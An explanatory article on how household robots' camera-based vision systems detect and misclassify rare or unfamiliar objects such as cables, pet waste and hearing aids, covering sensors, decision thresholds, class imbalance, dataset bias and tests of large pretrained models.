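# How household robots' vision handles rare and unfamiliar objects

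## What does a household robot see, and which objects are unusual to it?

Household robots do chores in or around a home with little supervision. The most familiar is the robot vacuum cleaner. Robot mowers cut lawns, and a few makers now offer robots with arms. Many of these machines carry a camera, and software uses its images to decide what to clean, what to avoid and what to pick up. Developers train this software on a large collection of labelled photographs, and it is most likely to make mistakes with objects that were rare or missing in that collection.

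How much an error matters depends on the machine. Vacuums are an established product, and *iRobot's New Roombas Can Clean Carpets 3x Deeper Than Older Models* (Davis, 2026) describes two that iRobot announced in September at $900 and $1,200. A vacuum that mistakes a cable for bare floor can wind it into the brush, which Digital Trends pointed out may jam the vacuum and damage whatever the cable was plugged into. Pet waste is worse, and *Obstacle Avoidance* (Lanctot, 2025), a guide to how RTINGS.com rates these machines, mentions owners who had to clean it out of the inside of the robot. A mower has blades, so it can hurt an animal that it fails to avoid, such as a hedgehog.

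Robots with arms can also make mistakes in handling objects. Roborock's Saros Z70 is a vacuum with a folding arm that lifts about 300 grams. According to Engadget's *The new robot vacuums that caught our eye at CES 2025* (2025), Roborock claims that it can identify 108 objects to move or avoid and learn up to 50 more. If it mislabels an object, it may carry off something it should have left alone. Larger machines are only beginning to reach buyers. Morgan (2026), in *Forget the LG CLOiD*, reported that Weave Robotics is taking pre-orders for Isaac 1, an $8,000 robot meant to fold laundry. The company 1X asks $20,000 for its humanoid NEO and promises the first American deliveries in 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. At first, NEO will do only basic chores on its own. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that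 an employee in a virtual-reality headset steers it by appointment for other chores, and that 1X has blocked cooking altogether. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, named crushed glassware as the obvious risk, because NEO still lacks reliable autonomy even though its hands can sense touch and control their force.

Humanoids from the company Figure completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, the best recent result for such robots in unfamiliar homes. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, nobody has peer-reviewed the result and the robot is not on sale. The percentage counts whole tasks, such as making a bed, so it does not separate vision errors from grasping or planning errors.

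### From a camera frame to an action

Robot vacuums offer the simplest example of what happens to an image. A vacuum's camera sits close to the floor and points forward. *Matching Multiple Perspectives for Efficient Representation Learning* (Pantazis and Salvaris, 2022) describes a research data set recorded by robot vacuums as they drove their normal routes through hundreds of homes of iRobot employees. They recorded about ten frames a second, each 640 pixels wide and 480 high. That resolution is low by the standards of a phone, and a cable two metres away fills very little of the image.

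Each frame goes to a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a label from a fixed list and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score isn't necessarily the probability that the label is right. As an invented example, the output for one frame might be "shoe, 0.94", "cable, 0.41" and "pet waste, 0.03". In the iRobot experiment, a second network assigned the labels. It sorted the contents of each box, shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, into 12 classes of things to avoid, including cables, socks, shoes, clothes and pet waste.

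Software then counts the box as an obstacle if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the robot treats the spot as floor and cleans it.

iRobot's patent *Image capture devices for autonomous mobile robots and related systems and methods* describes one way a robot can respond to an obstacle it detects. The robot slows down when it comes within a certain distance of the obstacle and turns away when it gets closer still. The owner can choose a low, medium or high sensitivity, which changes either the distance at which avoidance begins or how likely an obstacle must be to trigger it. The robot can also use earlier runs to estimate that likelihood, since a couch seen yesterday is probably still there, while a cord may well have moved. A patent covers possible designs, so it does not establish that any Roomba on sale works exactly this way.

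iRobot's *Camera, PrecisionVision™, and Obstacle Image Review* describes how its products place a temporary keep-out zone around a recognised object and can send the owner a photograph of it. According to iRobot's *Image Review Help*, if the owner calls the object a temporary obstacle or chooses "I'm not sure", the robot tries to clean there next time. If the owner replies that there is no obstacle, the robot ignores its own detections in that area. The owner can also add a lasting keep-out zone. TechRadar's *How do robot vacuums navigate?* gives a similar account of higher-end models in general, which go around the object and may photograph it and ask the owner about it. Roomba owners review the pictures after the run, so their answers can improve the next run but not the first encounter. Lanctot notes that robots that got stuck in the RTINGS.com tests sometimes worked themselves free. A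 robot that cannot free itself may notify the owner that it needs help, though some robots fail to detect that they are stuck.

### What range sensors and bumpers add

A camera is rarely a household robot's only sensor. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. Structured light projects a pattern, usually in infrared, over the area ahead and works out the shapes of obstacles from the reflection. The bumper, the oldest of these devices, is a movable front section that triggers a switch when it hits something heavy. According to Lanctot, such sensors can detect an obstacle without recognising it. This helps with unfamiliar objects, since a parcel in the hall blocks the laser even if the robot has no label for parcels.

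Most of this equipment is poor at detecting a cable lying flat on the floor. The two-dimensional lidar that robots commonly use for navigation measures in one horizontal plane, and Xue, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera*, note that charging cables, key chains and wallets lie too low for it, although they can tangle the wheels or tip a robot over. A cable is also too light to push in a bumper. A pair of cameras can measure depth by matching the same point in two images, but Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, point out that a wire covers so few pixels, often against a cluttered background, that the matching easily misses it. They add that overlooking part of a cable is riskier than overlooking a corner of a large object, because a safety margin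 around the rest of the object will usually cover the corner, while the robot may drive through the missed stretch of cable and pull a laptop off the desk.

Shiny floors cause the opposite error, because software may mistake the reflection of a plant for a real plant. Xue and colleagues used the robot's own motion to calculate how each point of the floor should shift between two frames. They could then distinguish real obstacles, which shift as objects above the floor would, from reflections, which shift as objects beneath it would. Their method outperformed those they compared it with on their collection of more than 3,400 images from 15 scenes. Dyson (2026) still tells buyers that even the best robot may struggle with very thin cables and with transparent or reflective objects. Cameras also need light, and iRobot warns that the lamp on its Roombas is too weak for running in the dark.

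So the low, flat things are left largely to the camera, and there the outcome depends on what the software learned.

### Three ways for an object to be unusual

A vision system learns from labelled images, which are called its training data. A robot can make mistakes with an object for three different reasons, but people often call any such object "unfamiliar" or "an edge case".

**A known object can look or lie differently from the training examples.** The training data may include thousands of labelled cables, most of them dark and stretched across pale floorboards. A white charging cable looped on a white rug resembles few of them. Viewpoint alone can make a known object unfamiliar, since a shoe seen from the toe at floor level looks little like a shoe in a catalogue. Pantazis and Salvaris tried to use this variety. They projected the bounding boxes onto a map of the floor, assumed that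 overlapping boxes showed the same object from different sides, and trained the network to give those views similar internal descriptions.

A **rare class** is a kind of object that the system was trained to recognize from few examples. Pet waste is the standard case. It is on the list of labels, but most runs in most homes produce no photos of it, so iRobot used handmade imitations when it developed the Roomba j7+.

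An **unknown class** is a kind of object for which the system has no label. A hearing aid on the carpet would be one for most robot vacuums. Which classes are unknown depends on the model. iRobot lists only cords and pet waste for its Roomba j6, so that model has no label for a sock, but several other Roombas have a list of ten kinds of object that includes socks. iRobot says its robots will probably avoid some unlisted obstacles too, which is plausible for objects that another sensor detects or that look like a listed hazard.

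Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the training data in kind or appearance. The hearing aid differs in kind and the white cable in appearance. A pile of pet waste may not be OOD. It can look just like the training examples, and the robot can still mislabel it because there were too few of them.

These cases need different remedies. More photographs of cables on rugs would help with the white cable, and more photographs of pet waste, real or imitated, would help with the rare class. Neither would help with the hearing aid. For that, the maker has to add a label or find a way for the robot to avoid objects it cannot identify. The lists of objects that robots can recognize have grown. In RoboCup@Home, a competition for domestic robots, a robot had to know about 25 objects as of 2018. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib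 and Paulus, 2019) considers that very far from a real home. Roborock (2026) claims that its Saros 20 recognizes over 300 object types. But a longer list partly turns unknown classes into rare ones, and its length doesn't show how many training examples each label has or how often the robot gets that label right.

### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of real hazards that the system finds. If there are 20 cables in a test flat and the robot recognises 17, its recall for cables is 85%. A false alarm occurs when the robot treats a harmless object or empty floor as a hazard. iRobot gives shadows, reflections and carpet patterns as typical causes. Lowering the detection threshold makes the robot find more hazards but also raise more false alarms.

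A detector's miss rate depends on whether one counts frames or objects. Pantazis and Salvaris report that a vacuum may see the same object between 3 and 20 times in one run. Suppose the detector finds a cable in half of all frames and the robot sees it ten times. If each detection were independent, the chance of missing the cable every time would be 1 in 1,024. The real chance is higher because a white cable on a white rug is hard to see in all ten frames, so repeated views help least with the objects that are hardest to detect.

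Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can hide a failure on rare classes. In an invented test with 950 shoes and 50 piles of pet waste, a model that correctly labels every shoe but only 10 of the piles has an accuracy of 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. In this test, it is the average of 100% and 20%, or 60%.

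The iRobot data show such a gap. The best classifier, trained on 261,695 boxes and tested on 27,626, reached 78.5% accuracy but 58.2% balanced accuracy. Matching different views of the same object had raised accuracy by 0.7 points and balanced accuracy by 1.7, which suggests that it helped the weaker classes more. This was a 2022 research model, so its scores don't measure the error rate of Roombas sold in shops. They also cover only the labelling of boxes, so they leave out any hazard the detector drew no box around.

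### When should the robot steer round?

The threshold still has to be chosen. The usual default for a two-way decision is 0.5, but this is most likely not the best choice, according to scikit-learn's documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. One kind of error is usually worse than the other. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, where cost can include wasted time or disgust as well as money.

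Let p be the probability that a hazard lies ahead, and let correct decisions cost nothing.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | C_miss | 0 |
| Steer round | 0 | C_false alarm |

Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Steering round has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Steering round is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss

and solving for p gives

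p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the usual default. If running over pet waste is 200 times as bad as leaving a patch of floor uncleaned (an invented figure), the threshold falls to 1/201, about 0.5%. Suppose the score in the earlier box marked "pet waste, 0.03" is a true probability. Counting one uncleaned patch as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.03 × 200 = 6 for driving on and 0.97 for steering round the spot. The robot should therefore avoid the spot, even though it is 97% likely to be harmless.

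If nudging a shoe is only four times as bad as skipping a patch of floor, the threshold for avoiding it is 1/5, or 20%. Lanctot makes the same argument about distance, saying that a robot should stay well away from pet waste but would leave large areas dirty if it gave shoes as much room. Caution about pet waste also has a drawback. Right at the threshold of 1/201, the robot makes 200 needless detours for each hazard it avoids, and an owner without pets might reasonably object.

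Estimating p is the harder problem. Elkan observed that one common type of classifier ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme, and he advised finding its working threshold by experiment. That takes a lot of data when the threshold is 0.5%. A maker checking whether boxes with a score near 0.005 really contain a hazard one time in 200 would need about 2,000 such boxes to expect even ten hazards. An unknown class has no score to check, because the model has no label for it.

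## Why are rare household hazards misclassified?

A robot's model may have a label for pet waste and still give that label a very low score for a real pile. One reason is that piles are rare. Other reasons include where the training photographs came from, how the object looks from the robot's position, and how a classifier turns its calculations into a label.

### A low starting probability

A classifier learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its average error over all training boxes is small. If only 1 box in 1,000 shows pet waste, errors on waste hardly affect that average, and a model that never predicted "pet waste" could still be right 99.9% of the time. Training on such imbalanced data therefore gives the model a low prior for pet waste, meaning a low probability assigned to that class before using any information from the image.

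Bayes' rule gives the effect of the prior. Suppose that an image is 20 times likelier to occur if the box contains waste than if it contains anything else. That sounds like strong evidence, but the probability of waste is only

P(waste | image) = (20 × 0.001) / (20 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. The image would have to be 999 times likelier under "waste" before waste became as probable as everything else put together.

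The 2% estimate is correct, since about one in 51 boxes with this much evidence contains waste and the other 50 contain things like dark socks and dead leaves. If running over waste is 200 times as bad as leaving a patch uncleaned, as in the earlier invented example, 2% is about four times the probability at which the robot should start steering around an object, so it should avoid all 51 spots. But if the software keeps only the most probable label, the robot doesn't use the 2% and drives over the waste.

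The prior can also be wrong for a particular home. In a flat with an untrained puppy, waste might account for 1 box in 50. The same image should then give a 29% probability of waste, but a model trained on data from average homes will still calculate 2%.

Developers can compensate by showing the model its few waste photographs more often or by counting errors on them more heavily. If training included as many waste boxes as other boxes, the model would give the same image a 20/21, or 95%, probability of being waste. The robot would then report waste at all 51 spots and be wrong at 50 of them. Neither method adds new piles, though. A model that has seen few of them may have learned poorly what waste looks like, and neither method can correct that. For example, a pile of an unfamiliar colour might seem only twice as likely under "waste" instead of 20 times.

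Pantazis and Salvaris's research classifier at iRobot had an accuracy of 78.5% but a balanced accuracy of 58.2%. Class imbalance could explain the gap. If a hypothetical classifier correctly labeled 85% of 900 cables but 30% of 100 piles of waste, its accuracy would be 79.5%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, would be 57.5%.

Many other combinations would also fit the iRobot figures. Pantazis and Salvaris give no figure for pet waste alone and don't list how many boxes each class had, so readers can't check whether the rarest classes had the lowest accuracy. Some classes may have been difficult for a reason other than rarity, as thin cables are.

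Their results suggest that more photographs in the same proportions would help only a little. They trained the last layer of the network, which assigns the labels, on different amounts of labelled data while keeping the mix of classes constant. Increasing the labelled boxes roughly 74-fold, from about 3,500 to all 261,695, raised accuracy from 75.5% to 78.5% and balanced accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2%. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so retraining all of it might have improved the results more.

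In one of their control experiments, a network with random internal numbers still reached 39.4% accuracy after its last layer was trained on all the labels. Guessing evenly among 12 classes would give about 8%. Random networks do preserve some information about an image, but part of the difference presumably comes from naming the common classes more often.

### Learning the room along with the object

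The number of photographs of a rare hazard can exaggerate how varied a model's training examples are. In the iRobot data, a robot sees an object 3 to 20 times per run. At that rate, 1,000 bounding boxes around pet waste would come from 50 to 333 encounters, and from even fewer different floors if some homes appear more than once.

With so few scenes, a model can reduce its training error by using anything that happens to appear with the object. If most of the waste photographs came from two rooms with pale tiles, for example, the model could treat pale tiles as evidence of waste and be less likely to recognize a pile on a dark rug. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut. It works well on test photographs from the same rooms, so an ordinary test won't reveal it. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), earlier work had found popular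 image collections so biased that a network could name the object even after researchers had removed it from the picture.

One might expect larger models and more varied data to have solved this by now. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested that expectation on several families of current models. They started from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. For every pair of kinds, they calculated how much more often the two share a photograph than chance would predict, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

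NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. NPMI is 1 for objects that always appear together, 0 for unrelated objects and −1 for objects that never appear together. For example, if toasters appear in 1% of photographs and microwaves in 2%, both would appear in 0.02% by chance. If both actually appear in 0.5%, the pair is 25 times as common as expected and has an NPMI of about 0.61. In COCO, toaster and microwave are a typical pair, and toaster and car are an atypical one.

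Gairola and colleagues then tested models on photographs of the same kinds of objects beside their most typical and least typical neighboring objects. Every model tested this way did worse when the neighboring objects were least typical. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for a large detector to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, a model trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs. The similar CLIP model, trained on 400 million pairs, had a gap of 9.5 points, so five times as much data had not narrowed the gap.

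Real photographs with unusual combinations may also be harder for other reasons, such as clutter. To control for this, the same researchers generated 5,523 artificial scenes in which an object appeared alone or with up to five partners. One model they tested was DINOv3, a vision network from Meta that they had trained further on COCO. Adding four typical partners lowered its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its labels that are right, from 91.3 to 88.6, while adding four atypical partners lowered it from 92.0 to 48.0.

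In an early version of these scenes, human raters named 98.3% of the main objects when they stood alone and 97.3% when they stood among objects that never appear with them in COCO, while the DINOv3 model's recall dropped from 98.0% to 67.0%. After further training on images with objects pasted into unlikely combinations, the model found 97.0% of the main objects, which is good evidence that the unusual combinations had caused the errors.

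This training helped much less on real photographs, where it reduced the gap only from 5.5 to 3.9 points. Some of the extra training scenes also came from the same image generator as the test images. The experiments show that current models still use shortcuts, but they don't measure how much those shortcuts hurt a robot vacuum's performance, because COCO has no label for cables or pet waste.

### Odd views, poses and light

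People usually photograph an object upright, from the front and large in the frame. *Objaverse* (2022) calls the preference for front views a persistent bias of image collections such as ImageNet. A robot vacuum takes pictures as it moves, and it may see a sock half hidden by a table leg or a cable end-on.

Pantazis and Salvaris measured how well training on ordinary photographs prepares a network to recognise objects in a robot's images. A small network trained on ImageNet reached 65.2% accuracy when they retrained only its last layer on labelled robot images. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when they first trained the whole network on the robot's images without labels. In this first stage, software randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured two copies of each picture, and the network learned to produce similar internal descriptions of both. Such changes can't show the far side of a shoe, so the researchers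 then matched real views from different positions. They limited the matching to objects within 0.7 metres of the camera. Greater distances made the results worse, perhaps because the software began to pair views of different objects.

Distance also makes recognition harder. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) tested ImageNet-trained networks on pictures from iCub, a humanoid research robot. The networks began to fail as a person moved an object away from the robot, because the objects in ImageNet tend to fill the picture. If a robot vacuum's 640-pixel-wide image covers an angle of 90 degrees, a pile 5 centimetres across is about 32 pixels wide at half a metre but only 8 at two metres, so the robot gets its best view just before it has to stop.

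The best-known test of unusual views is *ObjectNet*. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) wanted photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a model couldn't rely on any of them. According to MIT News, they hired freelancers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who received assignments on an app and photographed household objects in random poses. They collected 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. Earlier tests had left out situations such as a kettle in a bathroom, according to Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* (2019). The models of the time did 40 to 45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other tests.

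That well-known figure overstates the effect of odd poses. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argued that the original study had given the models whole cluttered scenes instead of just the part containing the object. A model that answered "table" for a photo of a teapot on a table would have been marked wrong. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency* cites work by Borji in which the drop was substantially smaller when the models were shown the object in isolation. This correction matters for robot vacuums because their classifiers normally receive an image cropped to a box around the object. Clutter is still a problem, though, since the detector has to draw that box.

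Scores have also improved greatly since 2019. *Perception Encoder* (2025) tested several image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. Each encoder compared each photograph with the written names of all the classes and chose the closest, without training on ObjectNet. Most studies use only the 113 ObjectNet classes that also occur in ImageNet, but this one also reported results for all 313.

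| Encoder | Size (parameters) | Accuracy, 113 classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 billion | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 billion | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 1.9 billion | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 1.1 billion | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 5.5 billion | 80.6% | 67.2% |

The largest Perception Encoder scored 88.2% on the usual 113 classes and 85.4% on ImageNet, so the old drop has disappeared for this model. ImageNet is harder in one respect, though, because the model must choose from 1,000 names. Other reports from the same year give broadly similar results. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists five encoders that scored between 73.0% and 82.2%, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 80.5% for a version of that network that can match images with text.

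All the encoders in the table score 9 to 14 points lower on the full set, partly because there are more possible answers. *Perception Encoder* also points out that the 113-class version favors models that do well on ImageNet's classes in particular, and those are the objects with plenty of photographs.

These results are less reassuring for models that run on a cheap robot than for those that run in a data centre. The small encoder is far weaker than the large one, yet it still has about eight times as many parameters as ResNet-18, the network in the iRobot experiment. People took ObjectNet's photos by following instructions on an app, so probably not many were taken from a vacuum's height, a few centimetres above the floor. However, a vacuum needs to distinguish perhaps a dozen hazards rather than ObjectNet's 313 types of object.

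Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered computer models of 51 objects without surroundings to isolate the effect of pose from that of background. Each picture came with two names, one of them right, so guessing would give 50%. Five vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. Even the best network, trained on 3.6 billion images, scored only 70.1% on the rotated objects. People got 98.9% of these right, usually after about two seconds. When the picture disappeared after 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to 69.8%, close to the networks' level.

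The researchers had used another network, EfficientNet, to select the rotated pictures, and it had failed on nearly half of them. This made the test harder for similar networks. On the pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well below the human result. Their mistakes suggest that they relied on details at the expense of overall shape. For example, they labelled a stretcher "matchstick", probably because its legs resemble matches.

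Models that learn from text as well as images varied widely in the same test. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. These models are now old, and their scores don't describe current ones. But the Gemini result shows that software could already recognize objects in unusual poses about as well as people in 2024, at least when it had only two names to choose from and used a model much too large to run on a robot vacuum's own processor.

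Some views remain difficult because they contain little information. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) found that large vision models lost accuracy on uncommon viewpoints and lost still more on "accidental" ones, from which an object's appearance is ambiguous. Seen exactly from the side, a coiled cable and the edge of a rug both look like a flat dark line. More training can't recover information missing from the image, but a robot may get a better view by driving a little further and looking again.

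There is less evidence on lighting. ObjectNet randomised background, rotation and viewpoint, and Ollikka and colleagues varied only the pose, so neither measures recognition in the dim light under a sofa or in the glare from a balcony door. Recolouring training images at random, as Pantazis and Salvaris did, should help with a colour cast, but it can't simulate a hard shadow that hides half of an object.

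A poor view makes a rare class harder to recognize than a common one because the rare class has a lower prior probability. Suppose that 1 box in 5 contains a cable and that a dim, partly hidden view still makes the image 20 times more likely if the object is a cable than if it is anything else. The probability of a cable is then 83%. If 1 box in 1,000 contains pet waste, equally strong evidence gives the 2% calculated earlier. Reaching 83% would require an image about 5,000 times more likely if the object is pet waste than if it is anything else.

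### Homes unlike those in the training data

Household objects differ between countries and between rich and poor homes, so a model can fail to recognize an object that is ordinary in the home where it is found. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, studied this with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. They tested commercial systems from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one network trained on public data. They counted a system as correct on a photograph if human judges accepted any of its first five labels.

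All six systems were more accurate on richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was around 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. Few households on $50 a month own a robot vacuum, so the differences between countries are probably more relevant to manufacturers.

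DeVries and colleagues suggest two reasons, both concerning what the photographs show. The object may look different, as a bar of soap does from a pump bottle, or it may be in a different place, as a toothbrush is in a home without a bathroom. The second reason is another instance of the shortcut problem. Several systems labelled a photograph of soap in a British home "sink" or "faucet", so they were evidently using the surroundings, which would not help them recognize soap kept elsewhere.

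Gaps in the training collections explain much of the misclassification. DeVries and colleagues used the locations attached to Flickr photographs to show that ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages contained far too few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. People had also gathered many of the images by searching for English words, and a search for the Hindi word for "wedding" or "spices" may return very different pictures. The iRobot data may have a milder form of this problem, because it came from the homes of the company's employees, which are probably more alike than its customers' homes.

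Recent models have improved less on Dollar Street than on ObjectNet. The largest version of Perception Encoder is almost 21 points more accurate than the smallest on the full set of ObjectNet classes, but only 10 points more accurate on a 58-class version of Dollar Street (62.3% versus 52.1%). These figures aren't comparable with those from 2019, when a system had five attempts. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well a vision model will handle unfamiliar data, and compares accuracy across income groups in a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models its method ranked highest were more accurate for all income groups, but the gain was larger for richer homes.

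Some apparent errors are disagreements about names. Dollar Street often labels an object by its function. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) mentions a straw mat labelled "bed", so a model that answers "straw mat" is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object. DeVries and colleagues found pots and pans under "refrigerator" because the household used them to keep things cool.

Results in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) point in the same direction. In one test, the largest model mislabelled 47 to 50% of the Dollar Street images, depending on the training data, but at most 6% of those in GeoDE, another collection from around the world. GeoDE has fewer classes, which accounts for part of the difference. But a model that hadn't learned what objects look like outside rich countries should have done badly on both. The income gap is better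 evidence of that failure than the overall error rate, but it may also be partly due to labels like the straw mat's, since DeVries and colleagues noticed such labels mainly in poorer homes.

### No way to answer "none of these"

One photograph in the 2019 study shows soap in a home in Nepal. All six systems gave "food" as their first label, and some also gave cheese, burgers or turmeric. A person who didn't recognise the soap might have said so, but an ordinary classifier can't, because it has to divide its confidence among the labels on its list.

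The usual formula for this is called softmax. The network first calculates a raw score z for every class, and the formula turns these into confidence scores that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

A robot's vision model that knows only cables, socks, shoes and pet waste might give a hearing aid raw scores of 4 for cable, 1 for sock, 0 for shoe and −1 for pet waste, because the hearing aid's curved tube looks slightly like a cable. The confidence in "cable" is then 54.6 / 58.7, or 93%. If every raw score were 10 lower, as might happen if the object resembled none of the four classes, the confidence would still be 93%, because all the exponentials would shrink by the same factor. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, so a high confidence means that "cable" fits better than the other names, even if it fits badly.

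The networks that Ollikka and colleagues tested choose from a fixed list of 1,000 classes. Raising the confidence threshold would not reliably catch a mistake like the one with the hearing aid, since a real cable may score lower than 93%. Some methods try to flag inputs that fit no class, and some newer detectors accept a text prompt naming the object to look for, which makes the list easier to extend.

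Unlike a classifier, a detector can leave an object without a label by drawing no box around it. This doesn't mark the object as unknown, because ordinary detector training treats everything without a labelled box as background. If a hearing aid appeared unlabelled in a training photograph, the detector learned to treat it like the floor. A system that uses a detector followed by a classifier, such as iRobot's research model, can therefore fail on an unknown object in two ways. The detector may miss the object, in which case the robot gets no signal from the camera to avoid it. Or the detector may draw a box, and the classifier must then choose one of its 12 names.

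Whether a misclassification causes harm depends on how the robot acts on it. A vacuum that mistakes a hearing aid for a cable will still steer around it, as it should, but a robot with an arm that mistakes pet waste for a sock may pick it up and put it in the laundry.

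## Do large pretrained models recognise rare objects?

To train a classifier to recognise hearing aids, a maker has to collect and label photographs of them. Large pretrained models might avoid that work. They learn from pictures and text, much of it from the web, and a user can ask them about an object by typing its name. If this worked for rare objects, a maker could teach a robot about hearing aids or dog waste in a minute.

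### How a model matches pictures to words

A vision-language model is trained on images and text and can name or reason about what an image shows. CLIP is one of the simplest. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on many captioned photographs adjusts both networks until the numbers for a photograph resemble those for its own caption more than those for other captions. Software can then compare any picture with any phrase, even one that nobody has used as a label.

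Suppose a robot crops its picture to the hearing aid and compares it with three phrases. In this invented example, the similarities are 0.31 for "hearing aid", 0.24 for "cable" and 0.12 for "sock". CLIP multiplies such values by about 100 before it applies the softmax formula, so small differences count for a lot:

confidence in "hearing aid" = e^31 / (e^31 + e^24 + e^12) ≈ 99.9%

Text makes the list easy to extend, but without "hearing aid" on it, the model would still choose "cable" with over 99.99% confidence.

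An open-vocabulary detector applies the same idea to parts of a picture. The widely used Grounding DINO takes a photograph and a phrase, proposes several hundred boxes and scores each by how well its contents match the words. Each box gets its own score instead of a share of a fixed total, so the detector can return no boxes. It detects only what the prompt names, so someone has to think to include hearing aids in the prompt before it can find one.

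Chat models such as GPT-5.5 don't need a list of object names. An image network converts pieces of the picture into input for a language model, which writes its answer word by word. A robot could use such a model to identify anything on the floor that might be dangerous.

Training on web-scale data should help models recognise rare objects because a tiny share of a huge collection is still a lot of pictures. If one in a million of the 2 billion image-text pairs used to train OpenCLIP showed dog waste (an invented share), the training data would include 2,000 examples, probably from nearly as many places. In a robot's own data, 1,000 bounding boxes might come from fewer than 100 encounters.

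Large pretrained models may still fail to recognise dog waste, because people rarely photograph it and mention it in captions even more rarely. Captions usually describe the main subject and leave out small objects at the edge of the picture.

### Testing a detector on dog waste

*ScatSpotter* (Crall, 2024) is one of the few direct tests on dog waste, a hazard that matters to robots. Crall photographed waste on walks for over four years, mostly in one city and mostly from three dogs. The version of the dataset accepted for a 2026 workshop has 9,296 phone images and 6,594 outlines of waste.

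Most of the images come in threes. Crall photographed the waste, the same spot after removing it, and something similar nearby, such as pine cones or leaves. As a result, about 65% of the images contain no waste, and a detector that draws a box around every brown lump will do badly.

The main score is average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and it usually falls as one lowers the threshold to raise recall. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, so it covers all thresholds at once. For example, suppose there are four piles in a test and a detector draws six boxes. In order of confidence, they are right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong and right, and the detector never finds the fourth pile. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third. Each correct box adds a quarter to recall,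 so

average precision = 0.25 × (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

A perfect detector would score 1.

Crall tested the "tiny" version of Grounding DINO twice, first as released and then after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). For comparison, Crall trained two ordinary detectors, each once from scratch and once starting from a version already trained on ImageNet. Crall took the 691 validation images, and other people took the 121 test images.

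| Detector | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | General images and text only | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | The same, then dog waste | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Mask R-CNN | ImageNet, then dog waste | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Mask R-CNN | Dog waste only | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| YOLO-v9 | ImageNet, then dog waste | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| YOLO-v9 | Dog waste only | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Without fine-tuning, Grounding DINO found only 25% of the pet waste in the validation images at its working threshold, and its F1 score of 0.20 implies that only about one in six of its boxes was right. After fine-tuning, it found 68%, and about four in five boxes were right. A vacuum that missed the other 32% would still be a poor choice for a dog owner. A manufacturer would set a lower threshold to find more of the waste, but average precision doesn't show how many false alarms that would cause,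 because it gives no extra weight to precision at high recall.

The unadapted detector probably scored higher on the test images, at 0.23, because it had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The test set has no "after" pictures and no pictures of lookalikes alone. This also makes the fine-tuned model's score of 0.70 harder to interpret. The model seems to have done just as well on pictures taken by other people, but the easier test set may have hidden a drop.

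Crall concludes that general models cover dog waste poorly. That is plausible, but the experiment used only one prompt, a term for animal feces, and people who post such pictures probably use other words. The result could mean that the training data included very few pictures of dog waste, or that it included them under another name. A larger detector might also do better, since this one has only 172 million parameters and was trained on millions of images, not billions.

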